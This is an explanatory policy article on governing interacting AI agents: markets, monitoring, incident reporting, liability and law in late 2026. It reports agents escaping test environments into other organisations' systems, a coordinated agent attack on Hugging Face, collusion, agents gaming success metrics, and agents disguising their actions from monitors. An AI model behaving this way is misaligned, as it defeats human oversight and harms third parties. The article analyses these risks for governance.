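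Governments have tried mission-oriented policies before, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge five criticisms of them by Kirchherr and colleagues. The policies treat a contested goal as obviously right, rely too much on control from the top, listen to too few kinds of people, favour chosen industries or solutions, and cause unintended harm. Agents may add to that harm by exploiting how the market measures success. Suppose the campus pays one credit for every kilowatt-hour saved compared with the previous month. A building that normally uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month could waste an extra 300 in the first month, return to normal in the second, and earn 300 credits without reducing its normal use.

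A separate currency could also keep trouble among agents away from the human economy. If a market let its users exchange no more than $50,000 worth of agent currency a day, agents rushing to sell could not pull out millions within minutes. This limit would slow the spread of a crisis but not prevent one, so people with money in the market could still lose it. Tomašev and colleagues don't recommend complete separation, which would make the market useless.

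They would combine these limits with several layers of supervision. AI monitors would flag suspicious activity, automated systems would freeze the accounts or transactions involved, and people would decide the hardest cases. This is faster than human review alone, but monitors that run on the same model as the traders may miss the same problems the traders do.

### Five areas for action

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo based on a workshop it had held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The foundation's announcement, *New Memo*, lists five areas for action. The obstacles in the table come from other evidence in the field.

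| Area | Proposal | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and registries of models | Cheap identities and rival standards |
| Evaluate | Tests for conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents | Too many possible groups to test |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Agents that disguise what they do |
| Report | Incident reports before failures spread | Damage to the reporting company's reputation |
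| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and conditions in purchasing contracts | Harm that is hard to trace to one party |

The areas depend on one another. For example, an insurer can't set a sensible premium without incident reports, and a report about an unidentified agent is of little use to investigators. The memo mostly leaves open who should do what, a question the foundation took up in a follow-up seminar.

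Reporting has an encouraging precedent. In 1988, a student's self-copying program infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, and the computing community created an emergency response team in response (Azhar, 2026, *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*). Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that no existing reporting system for AI committed a government or the industry to respond. They suggest letting agents file reports too, since an agent may be the only witness to another agent's misconduct. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make companies more willing to take part.

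Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers also publish regular "model deployment cards" on how their models behave in actual use. The cards could report models' attempts to escape from test environments and to collude. Developers already have most of the data, but if the cards were voluntary, each company could choose what to leave out.

### Who pays when many agents cause the harm

Tomašev and colleagues list seven reasons an agent might do damage: a faulty model, faulty surrounding software, bad input data, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, faulty safeguards, and misalignment that arises when agents interact. A court can at least try to find the person or company behind any of the first six, but in the last case every agent may have worked as its owner intended.

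Dividing liability equally among companies can leave each with too little reason to prevent a harm. Suppose agents from three companies will together cause a $90,000 loss unless one of the companies pays $40,000 for a check that would stop it. If a court divides the loss equally, each company pays $30,000, which is less than the cost of the check. None of them pays for the check, although it would save $50,000 overall. If the law instead makes one company liable in advance for the whole loss, that company will pay for the check.

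A workshop at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, based a proposal on this reasoning. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* describes assigning responsibility in advance for each stage, from configuring the model to connecting its tools and deploying it. The responsible party could face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay even if it had not been careless. However, lawmakers would have to guess correctly who can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that may differ from one group of agents to the next.

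Tomašev and colleagues would instead treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. A victim would then not have to prove which agent did what. But unlike a corporation, a swarm that forms overnight has no assets or directors, so courts or lawmakers would still have to decide which owners pay. The attack on Hugging Face is an easy case in this respect because all the agents were OpenAI's. A swarm with hundreds of owners would be much harder. An article on agent governance in Tech Policy Press argues that traceability should come before consistent liability rules.

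A few lawmakers are considering legal entities that people would own but agents would run. Argentina's Congress is debating one such bill, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026, according to Hadfield and colleagues. Customers could sue such a company directly if it broke a contract. But an owner could assign it a risky job and fund it with only $1,000, and a victim who lost $90,000 would recover almost nothing. Requiring the company to hold enough capital or insurance would reduce this problem. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that legal personhood is necessary, since existing law can hold the people and companies behind agents accountable.

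### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has no separate rules for agents that deal with one another, but some of its general duties affect them. Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not give a buyer's agent a similar right to know who runs the seller's agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could become part of the Article 50(1) duty.

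The EU AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help them comply, includes collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies to consider. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, will not apply until December 2027 under an amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

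The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

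Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to models before their release but excludes testing in real-world conditions. Whether it covers these tests may therefore depend on how the Commission treats a test that was meant to stay in a simulation but went beyond it.

The main new federal measure in the United States is a voluntary accord that six leading AI and technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments cover each company's own systems, so they could help prevent another escape from a test, but they do little about markets where agents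 from many companies interact.

Older American law covers some dealings between agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A company therefore can't escape a bad deal just because its agent made it.

### Three views of what to do next

Supporters of existing law can point to rules like this one. Courts already deal with fraud, broken contracts and negligence, and they can hold an agent's owner responsible without deciding what an agent is. Customers can take their business elsewhere, and insurers can charge reckless operators more. Rules written now might lock in bad standards or protect the largest companies from competitors. This view is most convincing when the owner is known, the victim notices the harm and the loss is large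 enough to justify a claim. It is weaker when buyers can't tell that they have been cheated, as with fake reviews, or when competition law doesn't cover the sellers' conduct.

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that the environment agents share needs as much investment as the training of individual models. In their example, a hundred fishing boats hear that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. If nobody penalises the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Better training would not solve this problem, because some developers will always train their agents badly or not try to align them. Enforcement is difficult because, although a marketplace can exclude agents that break its rules, nobody has that power over the whole internet.

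By September 2026, some experts were calling for stricter regulation of swarms (Wright 2026, *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation*). Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms altogether. He believes that people can supervise only a small group of agents, perhaps fewer than ten. The Hugging Face attack supports him on this point. He says the agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files, which would take a person about 580 hours to review at 30 seconds each.

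A limit on the number of agents is easier to check than a requirement that they behave well. But it would also have prohibited the team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer checked every step of that work, and nobody had to follow each agent. Companies might respond to the limit by running many groups of nine, which could still find one another. The limit might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack either, because OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. To prevent such an attack, a rule would have to limit which agents can reach one another and require the operator to test that the barriers between them hold.
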